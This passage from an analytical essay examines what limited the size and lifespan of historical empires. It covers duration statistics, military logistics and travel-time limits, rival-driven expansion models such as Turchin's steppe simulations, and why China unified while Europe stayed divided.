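Taagepera found no trend in how long empires lasted over five thousand years, although later empires had better roads, more writing and eventually the telegraph, and the largest of them were far bigger than early ones. The median duration of 78 large polities that had ended by 1997 was 130 years.

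That figure is lower than the others in this field partly because Taagepera leaves out the time an empire spent below half of its stable maximum size. By this measure, only 16 of his 78 polities lasted 300 years or more. The Parthian and Sasanian empires in Iran, which he counts as one, lasted 700 years, and the Ottoman Empire lasted 390. Constant risk fits these numbers well. With a median of 130 years, about 20 percent of the polities, or 16, would be expected to reach 300 years.

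Taagepera and Nemčok's 2024 book again finds no change over time. Its chapter *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires* gives a typical duration of 180 years for the top empires and 100 years when lesser but still major states are included. The top empires may have become so large because they survived longer and had more time to grow, so the difference doesn't show that size protects an empire. In 1997 Taagepera saw no link between size and durability.

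Whatever allowed empires to grow so much larger did not make them last noticeably longer. If the limit on size was internal and better communication relaxed it, rulers seem to have used the gain to hold more land, which may have left each empire about as hard to keep together as before. If rivals set the limit, better communication made no empire safer, because its rivals had the same roads and telegraphs.

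Taagepera also found that empires which grew slowly tended to last longer. He measured rise time, R, as the years an empire took to grow from 20 to 80 percent of its stable maximum. Duration, D, followed roughly

D = 25√R

with both in years. A rise of 16 years goes with a duration of 100, and a rise of 64 years with a duration of 200, so growing four times as slowly only doubles the duration. For Russia, which took 235 years to rise, the formula gives about 385 years from 1665, or until around 2050. Taagepera warned against reading this as a forecast, since half of all large polities outlast the formula.

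Empires that grew slowly tended to last longer, but the correlation is weak, and some of it is built into the definitions. Duration starts when an empire passes half of its maximum size, while rise time runs until it reaches 80 percent, so the last part of the rise counts towards both. Empires that enemies destroyed early also had no chance to rise slowly. The correlation is therefore only weak evidence that slow growth gave rulers time to build institutions and win over new subjects, which would point to an internal limit.

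### What the risk can reveal about causes

Even a perfect curve of risk against age would leave the cause open. Suppose that an empire can end either through internal breakdown or through conquest. If the two are independent, the hazards simply add up:

h(t) = h_internal(t) + h_external(t)

Arbesman's 0.45 percent could be 0.40 from internal causes and 0.05 from external ones, or the reverse. The total could also stay flat while internal decay grew and the threat from neighbours shrank. MOROS doesn't record why states ended, so nobody can use it to separate the two.

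Ciliberti nevertheless reads constant risk as a sign of outside pressure. He borrows the "Red Queen" effect from biology, in which a species keeps adapting but never gets any safer, because its competitors adapt too. An old empire may have learned a great deal, but so have its neighbours. Ciliberti adds that the average empire was still large when it ended. Those that lasted less than three centuries did not shrink beforehand, and the longer-lived ones shrank only in about the last fifth of their lives. Ciliberti takes this to mean that rare outside shocks, such as an invasion or a climate crisis, brought them down.

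That explanation is plausible, but internal causes can also produce both patterns. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that, from 221 BCE to 1911 CE, the risk of a Chinese emperor's reign ending didn't depend on how long the emperor had ruled. Half of the reigns ended within ten years, and the causes included illness and palace plots as well as invaders. An empire that faces a dangerous succession every decade or two could therefore have a constant risk of collapse even with no foreign enemies.

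An empire can also end suddenly without an outside shock. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models factions that choose between accepting the political order and rebelling at a loss to themselves. In the model, slight discontent was harmless until enough political inequality had built up, after which it could bring down the state. The state was least stable when its leaders were most powerful. Maps would show such an empire at full size until it broke apart.

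Rising risk is just as ambiguous. Scheffer and colleagues suggest internal causes, including growing inequality and damage to the environment. *The vulnerability of aging states* treats conquests, coups and droughts as immediate causes, and argues that a state's resilience decides whether it survives them. But risk would also rise if neighbours gradually copied an empire's army and methods. The levelling-off at 200 years fits that explanation rather well, because risk would stop rising once the neighbours had caught up, whereas internal decay has no obvious reason to stop then.

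Selection could explain why the risk levels off, though. *Frailty or resilience?*, a study of health in medieval London, discusses how hidden differences between people distort the death rates of a whole population. The same can happen with states. Suppose that half of them have a yearly risk of 1 percent and the other half 0.2 percent, and that neither risk changes with age. The average risk starts at 0.6 percent. After 200 years most of the fragile states have gone, and the average among the survivors is only about 0.33 percent. If each state's risk were also rising with age, the two effects could cancel out and keep the average constant. So states may go on decaying after the curve levels off, and even Arbesman's constant risk is compatible with some decay.

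How an empire ended may also have depended on its size. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* reports a simulation of agrarian states in which about 30 percent collapsed from internal conflict and growing neighbours annexed the rest. Large states had fewer rivals able to invade them, and all of the largest empires collapsed from within. The simulation is built so that internal conflict eventually overtakes any state that isn't annexed first, so it can't prove that real empires ended this way. But if the causes did depend on size in a similar way, survival curves that pool hundreds of states would mostly describe small states falling to their neighbours, even if no neighbour was strong enough to bring down the largest.

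## How far could a capital reach?

Survival curves can't separate internal decay from conquest, but historians can measure one internal limit, distance, more directly. A ruler needed messages, soldiers and food to travel, and they moved at very different speeds. Persian couriers took a week to cover a road that the Greek historian Herodotus reckoned took a marching army three months. A wagonload of grain might never arrive, because the animals pulling it would eat it on the way.

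### Messages, armies and grain

The best figures are for the Roman Empire. *The shape of the Roman world* (Scheidel 2013) uses ORBIS, a Stanford computer model of Roman travel around the year 200. ORBIS links about 750 places by 85,000 km of road, 28,000 km of river and canal, and 900 sea routes whose sailing times vary with each month's winds.

Couriers of the Roman state post averaged about 67 km a day by road, and armies marched 20 to 30 km. For grain, price mattered more than time. Scheidel used the maximum prices that the emperor Diocletian set in 301 to compare the cost of moving a load the same distance by sea, river and road. Compared with sea transport, river transport cost 5 times as much downstream and 10 times as much upstream, and wagons cost 52 times as much. Diocletian's prices may not match what people paid, but even if the real gap was half as large, wagons still cost 26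 times as much as sea transport.

How near a place was to Rome therefore depended on what was travelling. Grain cost less to ship to Rome from Britain than from central Spain. For soldiers, Carthage was closer than the Po Valley in northern Italy. The order of Roman conquests matched travel time much better than distance on a map, and Britain, Dacia (roughly modern Romania) and northern Mesopotamia were among the last places conquered. That order fits a limit set by travel time, though Scheidel grants that a conventional historian would explain it by the enemies Rome happened to meet.

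In 200 CE, the legions in Europe were 36 to 75 days' march from Rome, even at 30 km a day. Those in Asia were 16 to 19 weeks away by land. Troops from Italy would have needed more than two months to reach Britain, so if it revolted, the emperor had to rely on the three legions already there.

However, distance doesn't explain why the eastern half of the Roman Empire outlasted the western half. In 395, the border between them ran almost exactly where armies from Milan and Constantinople would have taken the same time to arrive. Cádiz was as far from Milan as Alexandria was from Constantinople. Yet the western empire collapsed within a century, while the eastern one lasted another thousand years.

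### An army that carries its own food

ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a series by the military historian Bret Devereaux, gives figures for working out how long an army could feed itself. A soldier ate about 1.36 kg of food a day. A modern reconstruction of a Roman soldier's pack and equipment weighed 54.8 kg, including 11.8 kg of food, enough for nine or ten days. A mule could carry another 130 kg, but it ate 2.25 kg of barley a day, plus 4.5 kg of hay if no grass grew by the road.

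With m mules per soldier, the food lasts for

D = (11.8 + 130m) / (1.36 + am)

days, where a is the weight of feed that one mule eats in a day. The top line is the food the army carries, and the bottom line is what it eats each day.

| Mules per soldier | Days of food, with grass along the road | Days of food, without grass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 |
| 1 for every 10 soldiers | 16 | 12 |
| 1 for every 2 soldiers | 31 | 16 |
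| 1 each | 39 | 17 |
| Unlimited | 58 | 19 |

As the number of mules grows, the soldiers' food hardly matters, and D approaches 130/a, the time a mule takes to eat its own load. These figures are too high because they leave out the mule drivers' food. Adding wagons also brings diminishing returns. ACOUP cites a calculation in which one wagon doubles the range of thirty infantrymen from 120 to 240 miles. Reaching about 400 miles takes six wagons, and doubling the range again takes more wagons than men.

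Donald Engels reached a harsher conclusion in his 1978 book on Alexander the Great's supplies, which ACOUP calls the standard reference, though dated. Bagnall's review of the book, *Alexander the Great and the Logistics of the Macedonian Army* (1980), gives Engels's limit as 7 to 10 days' provisions, however many animals the army took. Most of the disagreement is about feed. By Engels's figures, as given in History of War's *Defence Logistics in Military History*, a pack animal carries 250 lb and eats 20 lb a day, so it eats its whole load in 12 or 13 days.

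Engels also concluded that an army could draw supplies overland only from places within four days' travel. By his figures, a pack animal that walks four days from a granary and four days back eats 160 lb and delivers 90 lb. At six days' distance it delivers only 10 lb. According to Macmillan's *Taking Measure*, Alexander's army averaged about 15 miles a day in good conditions, so it would cover a little under 100 km in four days.

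That is close to the limit of about 90 km that History of War gives for most early rulers, in a passage drawing on the sociologist Michael Mann. Mann argued that such kings kept their professional armies in reserve, mainly as a threat. Using the army was so difficult that a king left local elites alone as long as they paid tribute.

Alexander got much further by using ships and his allies' supplies. *Transportation as a Constraint*, an essay based on Engels's numbers, calculates that one 400-ton merchant ship could carry as much as 4,000 horses. Alexander crossed the Sinai with a fleet alongside, and elsewhere he often arranged for allies to store supplies along his route. He planned to use a fleet again on his way back from India, along the desert coast of Gedrosia in modern Pakistan and Iran, but the monsoon winds kept it from sailing until late October, and Engels estimated that three-quarters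 of the army died.

An army's range depended on whether people ahead of it would provide food. Inside an empire, governors could fill granaries before the troops arrived, but beyond the frontier the enemy could empty or burn its own stores. So supply probably limited conquest more than it limited how much land an empire could hold.

### The fourteen-day rule

In *Quantitative Dynamics of Human Empires*, Marchetti and Ausubel measure the limit in travel time instead. They studied 20 empires and concluded that empires stop expanding when their edge is 14 days from the capital by the fastest transport available. Inca runners, for example, needed 14 days to carry a message from Cuzco to the furthest part of the empire.

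Marchetti and Ausubel's evidence for the 14-day rule is a set of examples in the text. The statistical part of their study doesn't test the rule. They fitted S-shaped curves to each empire's growth, mostly using Taagepera's areas, and their summary table gives each empire's growth time, midpoint and final area, but no travel times.

The choice of cases is also odd. The 20 were picked from a much longer list and are described as "extreme examples". One is the European Union, which countries join voluntarily.

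Marchetti and Ausubel admit that Spain, Portugal, Britain, France, Russia and the Mongols all had territory more than 14 days from the capital. These are six of the seven largest empires in their table, so the 14-day rule fails for most of the empires whose size most needs explaining. They suggest that Britain and Spain, which ruled distant lands through viceroys, were commonwealths. But they also define an empire as the region where a sovereign collects taxes, and Spain taxed its American colonies. Excluding empires because they outgrew the rule would make the rule impossible to refute.

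Empires with equally fast messengers also differed greatly in size. Aztec runners were as fast as Inca runners, but the Aztec empire covered about 0.28 million km², roughly a seventh of the Inca empire's 2 million. Rome, the Ottomans and the Mughals all levelled off near 4 million km², which Marchetti and Ausubel attribute to the speed of horses. But with much the same animals, the Caliphate reached 10 million and the Delhi Sultanate only 2.6 million. Marchetti and Ausubel say that neighbours usually contain an empire before it reaches the limit, which would explain the small empires but not why the largest ones exceeded it.

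Their explanation for the 14-day limit is biological. A round trip takes 28 days, about a lunar month. They argue that women's fertility once followed the moon, so men had to settle their ranking again every month, and that submission to a chief still wears off unless the chief renews it monthly. They call this "a daring anthropological leap" and offer no hormone measurements or evidence that provincial governors met their kings every month. A simpler explanation would be that slow news gives a revolt longer to spread, but then control should weaken gradually with distance instead of failing at 14 days.

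### Testing the rule on Persia

Persia is a good test because its couriers were so fast. They changed horses about every 14 miles along the Royal Road between Sardis, near the Aegean, and Susa, in what is now Iran. According to Marchetti and Ausubel, they covered its 1,600 miles, or about 2,575 km, in a week. At that speed a courier could travel 5,150 km in 14 days. A circle of that radius has an area of

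π × 5,150² ≈ 83 million km²

An army marching 25 km a day would cover 350 km in the same time, which gives

π × 350² ≈ 0.4 million km²

At its peak the Persian empire covered 5.5 million km². That is about a fifteenth of the couriers' circle and 14 times the army's.

Both circles are crude estimates, because real roads wind, much of the larger circle is sea, and few routes were as good as the Royal Road. But halving the couriers' radius still leaves a circle of 21 million km², nearly four times the empire's area. Marchetti and Ausubel also report that relays could reach the remotest areas in 15 days, which would fit their rule. If so, the Persians already knew how to relax the limit, by building more roads like the one to Sardis. Slow messages also can't explain why Persian expansion stopped in Greece, only a few hundred kilometres beyond Sardis.

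So message speed can't have been the only limit on Persia. Persian kings also held far more land than an army from the capital could reach in two weeks. If the empire had been a circle with the capital in the middle, its edge would have been about 1,320 km away, or 53 days' march. Scheidel's averages for Rome's European legions are similar, at 47 days from Rome in 14 CE and 51 in 200 CE. Two empires are not enough to establish a new rule, and Rome's Asian legions were much further away, but both cases suggest that rulers could manage with reinforcements nearly two months away.

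### Strength and distance

The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed a more general way to think about distance in 1962. Pickering (2012), in *Proximity, maps and conflict*, quotes his summary, "the further, the weaker". A state is strongest at home, and the power it can apply declines with distance. Boulding called this decline the loss-of-strength gradient. In its simplest form it is a straight line:

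strength at distance x = H − sx

H is the state's strength at home and s is the strength it loses per kilometre.

Suppose state A has a strength of 100 and loses 5 for every 100 km. With no rivals, it could reach 2,000 km before its strength ran out. Now put state B, with a strength of 60 and the same rate of loss, 1,000 km away. A can bring only 50 to B's capital, so B survives. Their strengths are equal 900 km from A, where each can bring 55, and a border there would give A less than half the reach it would have alone.

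If better transport then halves the rate of loss for both states, A can bring 75 to B's capital and conquer it. The same improvement helps the stronger state more, because distance had been protecting the weaker one. Better transport can therefore weaken an external limit even when rivals have it too, unless those rivals are about equally strong at home.

Boulding's model is hard to test because nobody has a good measure of strength. In 1962 Boulding thought one was possible, but by 1989 he considered it "virtually impossible". Pickering measured the distance between modern states in ten ways and argues that distance still matters for whether states fight, but that doesn't show how large an empire could become. Assuming that strength falls steadily with distance is also too simple for ancient armies, which lost little strength along a friendly coast and could lose most of it in a desert.

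How far a state expands may also depend on the fixed cost of entering a conflict, which *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* adds to Boulding's model. In the paper's laboratory experiment, players were more likely to end up with exclusive territories when that cost was higher. A state might likewise leave alone some land that its army could reach.

### Why empires spread east to west

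If courier speed alone had set the limit, empires on open land should have stretched roughly as far from north to south as from east to west. *East-West Orientation of Historical Empires and Modern States* (Turchin, Adams and Hall, 2006) measured 62 historical empires of at least a million square kilometres, excluding European overseas empires. Nearly 80 percent were wider from east to west than from north to south, including all those above 10 million square kilometres. The Mongol Empire was about twice as wide as it was tall.

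Turchin and his co-authors tested an idea from the geographer Jared Diamond, who argued that crops and livestock spread more easily along lines of latitude because the climate varies less. They propose that conquest also spreads more easily in these directions, because an army can keep fighting the way it knows and officials can govern people who live much like those they already rule.

Supply also helps explain why large empires tended to spread east-west. ACOUP points out that steppe ponies can live on grass alone, so they don't need to carry their own grain while they stay on the steppe. The largest north-south exceptions also stayed in familiar country: Egypt followed the Nile, the Incas followed the Andes, and the Khmer empire lay within tropical forest.

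Most of these empires were in Eurasia, which extends much farther from east to west than from north to south, so some of the pattern would probably appear even if climate made no difference. Rivals may also explain part of it. Russia reached the Pacific by the middle of the 17th century but did not finish conquering the steppes and deserts of Central Asia until the late 19th, partly because strong nomadic confederacies stood in the way.

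Turchin and colleagues found that the pattern was weaker among large modern states and statistically detectable only when they left out South America. They attribute this weakening partly to cheaper transport and partly to states' claims on nearly empty land, such as Algeria's Sahara.

### Delegation as a substitute for speed

A ruler whose orders travelled slowly could give fewer of them and leave other decisions to governors. Persia had 23 provinces by Marchetti and Ausubel's count, so the average province covered about 240,000 km². If a province of that size were round, a governor at its centre could march his own troops to the edge, 276 km away, in 11 days. An army from the capital might need almost two months to reach the empire's frontier. Real provinces varied a great deal in size and shape, but the calculation shows how delegation could make up for slow armies.

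Delegation also reduced the number of people the king had to watch. Couriers carried messages between him and his governors, and inspectors known as the king's "eyes and ears" toured the provinces and reported on conditions there.

Food was less of an obstacle because most provinces could feed themselves, and a garrison that ate local grain did not need supplies from the capital. Mann (1977), in *States, Ancient and Modern*, notes that about 90 percent of people in the Roman and Chinese empires worked the land at or just above subsistence, often on estates that traded little with one another. Trade could not hold such large areas together, so the empires depended on political and military power, and they reached well beyond any connected economy.

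Spain ruled most of its American empire through viceroys for about three centuries, though Marchetti and Ausubel consider such rule "weak and dangerous". They also attribute Portugal's loss of Brazil to distance. The Portuguese court moved to Rio de Janeiro when Napoleon invaded, and Brazil declared independence in 1822, soon after the court returned to Lisbon. But Portugal had held Brazil from the same distance for about three hundred years, so distance alone can't explain why Brazil left when it did.

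A governor with an army might turn it against the ruler. In the 260s, a breakaway "Gallic empire" formed in Rome's western provinces. Scheidel finds that its core covered roughly the area that troops from Cologne could reach sooner than troops from Milan could. In the 4th century, Rome grouped its provinces into four large prefectures whose borders had little to do with travel time from their centres, and none of the four became a separate state. Four cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that emperors who wanted loyal deputies had some reason to give them districts that were awkward to govern.

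## Did rivals stop empires from growing?

Persia stopped expanding at Greece because the Greeks defeated two invasions. About 150 years later, Alexander conquered the whole empire. Rivals could therefore limit an empire's size or its lifespan.

Neighbours could also block an empire's growth for centuries before it collapsed from within, and an empire that stopped growing for internal reasons could later fall to an invader. How empires ended is therefore only weak evidence of what had stopped their growth.

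### How empires ended

Conquest ended many empires. Spain destroyed the Inca state, and the Mongols extinguished Song China. It is harder to find out how common such endings were. We can't calculate the share from MOROS, because Kemp has so far marked causes only for Chinese dynastic changes that followed coups or the rise of internal warlords. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* implies that neighbours annexed about 70 percent of the states in its simulation, but this isn't a count of historical states.

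The five empires that set size records after 600 BCE are a small sample, but their endings are well known. Only Persia fell to a conqueror while still near its full size. Rival heirs split the Xiongnu and the Mongols. Provinces broke away from the Caliphate long before the Mongols sacked Baghdad in 1258, and most of Britain's colonies became independent in the decades after 1945.

Even these cases are hard to classify under a single cause. OER Project's *Empires Fall* attributes Alexander's success partly to civil wars and assassinations that had already weakened Persia. Britain gave up most of its colonies after two exhausting wars against other great powers. Turchin's *State formation and empires* summarizes research which found that foreign incursions and ecological disasters brought down China's Qing dynasty only in combination with growing unrest at home.

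A better sign that rivals were holding an empire back is that it grew when they weakened. Steppe nomads blocked Russia's way south for centuries, until mounted troops with gunpowder weapons allowed Russia to match and then subdue them. Qing China destroyed the Dzungars, the last great steppe power, in the 1750s and annexed their land. Both empires could evidently hold this land once nobody was strong enough to keep them out. But their own armies had also improved, so the rivals' weakness wasn't the only change.

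Military advantages tended not to last. *Rise of the war machines*, a study of military technology up to the Industrial Revolution, argues that once a weapon proved effective, nearby societies had to adopt it or risk their survival. Horse-mounted warfare spread this way among nomads and neighbouring farming states. Societies also improved their defences. For example, armourers turned to chain mail, scales and plate as bows and crossbows became better at piercing armour.

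### Enemies that made empires larger

Rivals could also make an empire grow. Turchin (2009), in *A theory for formation of large empires*, proposes that nomads and farmers drove each other to form ever larger states. His "mirror-empires" model works roughly like this:

1. Nomads are hard to tax. They fight well, they can move away with their wealth, and they can't store livestock as farmers store grain. A large nomadic polity therefore has to live off farmers, by raiding them, extorting tribute or controlling trade routes.
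2. As farming states grow, small bands of nomads can no longer extort much from them, so the nomads join together in larger confederations.
3. The larger confederations are more dangerous, which pushes farmers to unite in bigger states with bigger armies.
4. A bigger farming state is also a richer target, so the nomads have a reason to unite on a still larger scale.

Turchin based the model on East Asia, where the great steppe confederations and Chinese empires often rose at about the same time. The Xiongnu faced the Qin and Han dynasties, and the Turks faced the Sui and Tang. By Turchin's count, 14 of China's 15 unifications began in the north, near the steppe, and the only exception was the Ming. Almost all the capitals were also in the north, even after the economic centre had moved south to the Yangtze valley by about 1000 CE. A ruler concerned only with safety or tax revenue would have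 put the capital elsewhere.

To test the idea more widely, Turchin counted more than 60 "mega-empires" between 3000 BCE and 1800 CE, each covering at least a million square kilometres at its peak. Over 90 percent arose in or next to the dry belt that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi. Turchin and Gavrilets (2009), in *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies*, count 65 and list the exceptions, which are the Khmer, Inca, Roman and Carolingian empires, and perhaps Lithuania-Poland. Their count excludes the overseas empires of modern Europe.

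The 90 percent figure overstates the evidence. The count includes steppe confederations such as the Xiongnu, which could hardly have arisen anywhere else. It also treats successive dynasties in northern China as separate cases, although they shared the same land and neighbours. Such large states also meet the "next to" test easily. A circular empire of a million square kilometres has a radius of about 560 km, so it could start well away from the dry belt and still reach it.

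Turchin and Gavrilets avoid this last problem by looking at where empires began. Of nine unifications of South Asia, most of them partial, three started in the north, one in the west and five in the north-west, where the dry belt enters the region. Native dynasties unified ancient Egypt four times, always from the south, which then bordered on grassland with herders. These are better tests than the worldwide count, though the sample is small. Egypt also fits only loosely, because its first unifications came long before anyone there fought from chariots or on horseback.

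In Turchin's account, the steppe frontier mattered because defeat there could mean extermination, which gave provinces a strong reason to stay together. *Warfare and the Evolution of Social Complexity* compares what happened to the people of conquered cities and finds that genocide was about ten times as common in steppe-frontier wars as in wars between culturally similar groups.

An empire united by the threat of outside enemies may fall apart once those enemies are gone. Turchin and Gavrilets therefore think a stable world state is unlikely, since it would have no outside enemies.

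### Three thousand years of simulated war

Turchin, Currie and colleagues turned the theory into a simulation in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013). They divided Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 km across. Every square with farming began as an independent polity, and the polities fought their neighbours from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE.

Each square can have "ultrasocial" traits, meaning norms and institutions that help millions of people cooperate, such as a professional bureaucracy or trust between ethnic groups. These traits benefit the whole society but burden each community, so communities lose them far more easily than they gain them. If losing a trait were 100 times as likely as gaining it, only about 1 percent of communities would have it without war.

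War favours the traits because they make a polity stronger:

power = 1 + βUS

U is the average number of traits per square, S is the number of squares in the polity, and β sets how much the traits add. Defenders on high ground get a bonus. The chance that an attack succeeds is

(attacker's power − defender's power) / (attacker's power + defender's power)

Suppose two polities have ten squares each on flat land and β is 1. If one averages three traits per square and the other averages one, their powers are 31 and 11. The stronger polity wins a square in 20/42 of its attacks, or about 48 percent. The formula gives the weaker polity a negative chance, so its attacks always fail.

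Military technology starts in the squares beside the steppe and spreads outwards. The more military technology the winners have, the more likely a defeated square is to take on their traits, whether by conversion, assimilation or the removal of its people. Cooperative institutions therefore spread first near the steppe.

Turchin and colleagues compared the simulation's results with historical maps, drawn a century apart, of every polity larger than about 100,000 square kilometres. They measured how often each of the 2,647 farming squares had belonged to such a polity in each of three millennia. They then switched off parts of the simulation to see how much worse it matched the maps.

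| Version of the simulation | 1500–500 BCE | 500 BCE–500 CE | 500–1500 CE | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 56% | 65% | 47% | 65% |
| High ground gives no protection | 31% | 46% | 35% | 48% |
| Military technology has no effect | 8% | 8% | 2% | 16% |
| Military technology starts in random places | 3% | 11% | 0% | 17% |

*Share of the variation in the historical maps that each version explains.*

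The steppe clearly matters a great deal to the simulation, but every version includes war and rivals. When military technology has no effect, polities still conquer one another, and the only difference is that war is equally transformative everywhere. The drop from 65 to 16 percent therefore shows that the simulation depends on something spreading outwards from the steppe, but it doesn't show what would happen to an empire with no enemies.

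The simulation also has an internal limit built in. Every year a polity may dissolve into its separate squares, with a probability of

δ₀ + δₛS − δₐU

where the δs are constants. The risk goes up with size and down with the number of cooperative traits. Other things being equal, a simulated empire with no neighbours would therefore become more likely to break up as it grew. Rivals raise the limit by spreading the traits that hold large states together, so the good fit is compatible with an internal limit on the size of empires.

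### Other explanations of the same maps

Thomas (2014) objects in *If we have mis-communicated, should we call the whole thing off?* that the labels in the simulation are interchangeable. "Ultrasocial traits" could be any resource that makes a region powerful, and "warfare" could be any process by which one polity absorbs another, including migration and colonization. Thomas also thinks the researchers should have tested a rival model, and suggests one that leaves out military technology and has complex societies spread from Egypt, Mesopotamia, the Indus and northern China along trade routes and fertile land.

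Turchin, in *How Do You Fit an Elephant?*, answers that ultrasocial traits differ from ordinary resources because they put the communities that have them at a disadvantage. A good climate is useful to everybody, whereas a trusting society is vulnerable to groups that exploit it. He concedes that any model can be interpreted in infinitely many ways, and challenges critics to build a model that fits better. He also points out that every region in his simulation starts out the same, yet Egypt, Mesopotamia and northern China emerge as early centres. Thomas's alternative would put these centres in by hand, so a good fit would be less impressive.

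Thomas has a stronger point about terrain. The simulation uses elevation to represent how hard a place is to attack, but a high plateau can be flat and easy to ride across. Thomas suspects that this choice artificially keeps empires off the plateaus of Central Asia. Turchin and colleagues replied that elevation wasn't a strong predictor, yet removing its effects lowers the share of variation the simulation explains from 65 to 48 percent.

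*Repeated Demographic-Structural Crises Propel the Spread of Large-scale Agrarian States* (2016) presents a rival model in which civil wars spread large states. When a state breaks apart, each faction has its own base, and a faction based near the old frontier can conquer land that the original capital couldn't reach. This simulation explained 60 percent of the variation, nearly as much as the one built around the steppe. Both include wars between states, but they explain the spread of large states very differently.

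Other evidence helps a little to tell the models apart. The civil-war model failed to produce several of the largest empires, including Rome and Persia. The steppe model did not reproduce the sharp rise in the size of empires after 600 BCE, and it produced thousands of tiny, short-lived states that don't appear in the historical record. Comparing the models with maps of where large states existed was too weak a test to reveal these failures.

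*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* combines the two mechanisms and explains 73 percent of the variation. It is by the same modeller as the civil-war simulation. In the model, farmers support a class of warriors, who annex a region when they can bring 20 percent more fighters to it than its current owner. The number they can bring falls quickly with distance, because supply officers also need supplies. Nomads in the western steppe take up cavalry in 1000 BCE, and it spreads across the steppe over about 500 years. Farming states under threat improve their armies, and the nomads form a confederation when about 6 million farmers are within reach of one tribe.

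Without the nomads, the simulation produces no very large empires. But removing them also removes the main cause of military improvement, because farming states improve their armies only when they face a more efficient rival. The study partly addresses this problem with a version in which armies improve steadily as the world's population grows. All states gain equally in that version, and the map fills up with fairly large states that are too evenly matched for any to dominate, as we would expect if rivals limit the size of empires.

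But even without strong rivals, a simulated state stops growing when it runs out of farmland or reaches the limit of its supply lines. Its warrior class keeps growing, and eventually the warriors fight one another over a fixed amount of wealth. All the largest simulated empires ended in such civil wars. A rival that blocks an empire's expansion can bring on the same crisis sooner, so rivals may have set off some collapses that look purely internal.

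The 73 percent also depends on choices informed by the historical record. For instance, the threshold of 6 million people makes the first confederation appear around the time of the Scythians, so the timing isn't independent support for the theory. Nomads and farming states also can't conquer each other in the simulation, so it can't reproduce the Mongol conquest of China.

Simulations like these can show that a few rules on a realistic landscape are enough to produce roughly the right pattern, but not that those rules capture the real cause when different rules do nearly as well. Turchin and colleagues tested their simulation on 7,941 data points, but that number overstates the amount of independent evidence because neighbouring map squares usually belonged to the same empires. Rome alone would fill several hundred squares at its peak.

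*Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) used statistics instead of a simulation. It found that large societies were more common near the steppe and in places with a longer history of farming. But it covered the same continents as the simulation over a similarly long period, so it is only partly a new test. The Americas would provide a more independent one, because they had no horses or steppe cavalry before Europeans arrived. The Incas still built a very large empire there, so an empire could grow that large without being near the steppe.

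### China and Europe

From the third century BCE, the gaps between China's unifications rarely lasted more than a century, but nobody reunited Europe after Rome. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* gets this contrast wrong. It predicts that Europe after 500 CE had a few very large states, much like China's, instead of the many smaller ones that competed there.

*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) attributes the difference to the direction of threats. China's most dangerous enemies came from the northern steppe, while Europe faced weaker threats from several sides. To see why this could matter, suppose an empire with a strength of 100 rules a strip of land 2,000 km long, and its army loses 5 units of strength for every 100 km it marches. If the threat comes from one end, the empire can put its capital there and use its full strength. If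 the strip were divided into two equal states, the one on the frontier would have a strength of only 50.

Now suppose enemies threaten both ends. An empire with its capital in the middle can bring a strength of 50 to either end, but not to both at once. Two separate states with capitals at opposite ends can each use a strength of 50 at their own end. The empire no longer has a military advantage, and may do worse if the enemies attack together.

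The Carolingian empire fits this argument well. Turchin and Gavrilets describe how, in the 9th and 10th centuries, Saracens attacked it from the south, Norse from the north-west, Wends from the east and Magyars from the south-east. Strong new states later grew up on the different frontiers, including Castile, France, Brandenburg and Austria. War seems to have built states in Europe as it did in China, but in Europe it built several at once.

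*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) tests Jared Diamond's idea that mountains and seas divided Europe into separate cores while China had fewer barriers. In the paper's simulation, either terrain or the location of productive farmland was enough on its own to unite China and keep Europe divided. Farmland had this effect because northern China had a large fertile core from which one state could conquer the rest of China.

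Koyama and Sng worked on both papers, and both explanations may be partly right. But the explanations have different implications for what would have happened without the steppe nomads. China would have been much more likely to stay divided if the direction of threats was decisive, but it would probably have united anyway if the land was decisive. China's history doesn't provide a direct test, because China had both a dangerous northern frontier and a fertile northern core.

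Currie and colleagues found no support for the idea that large states were more common where the land was naturally better for farming. This suggests that fertile land alone was a poor predictor of where empires would form. It doesn't refute the argument about China's fertile core, which depends on how good land was distributed as well as how much there was.

Terrain alone doesn't easily explain why Europe was divided after Rome fell, because Rome had ruled much of it for centuries with the same mountains and seas. Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) treats Rome as the exception to be explained, and argues that the conditions that let it dominate the Mediterranean never returned. Scheidel accepts that geography and distance from the steppe mattered, but also stresses that after Rome fell, kings lost the ability to raise large taxes, and nobles, the Church and cities gained power of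 their own. By this account, Europe's rulers were limited by weakness at home as well as by rival rulers. China's system of administration presumably made the weakness at home less severe there.

Once Europe had several strong states, competition helped to keep it divided. P2P Foundation's *Cultural Multilevel Selection* quotes Turchin's reading of Scheidel, in which rivalry forced European rulers and subjects to cooperate even though rulers wanted absolute power and subjects didn't want to pay taxes. Competition had helped to enlarge Chinese empires, but it made European states stronger without uniting them, because their rivals were under pressure to improve too.

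European states could also combine against whichever of them was strongest. By 1812 Napoleon controlled or had allied with most of the continent. He lost most of his army in Russia that year, largely to hunger, cold and disease, but raised another within months. A coalition that included Russia, Prussia, Austria and Britain defeated the new army in 1813, and by the end of 1815 France was roughly back to its borders from before its wars of expansion.

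## Did empires decay from within?

Defeating Napoleon took a coalition of several strong states. Rome in the second century and Qing China in the eighteenth had few neighbours that could have joined one. If internal decay alone was enough to limit an empire, it should show up in cases like these, before any strong rival arrived.

Historians and social scientists have proposed four main causes of decay: officials exploit their distance from the ruler, administrators multiply, elites fight over too few positions, and groups lose the solidarity that once made them powerful. An empire could suffer from any one of these without the others.

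### Officials who are hard to watch

Agency cost is what a ruler loses because officials have their own aims and know things the ruler does not. In *Size and Dynastic Decline* (2011), the economist Tuan-Hwee Sng modelled how this cost affects taxation in a large realm.

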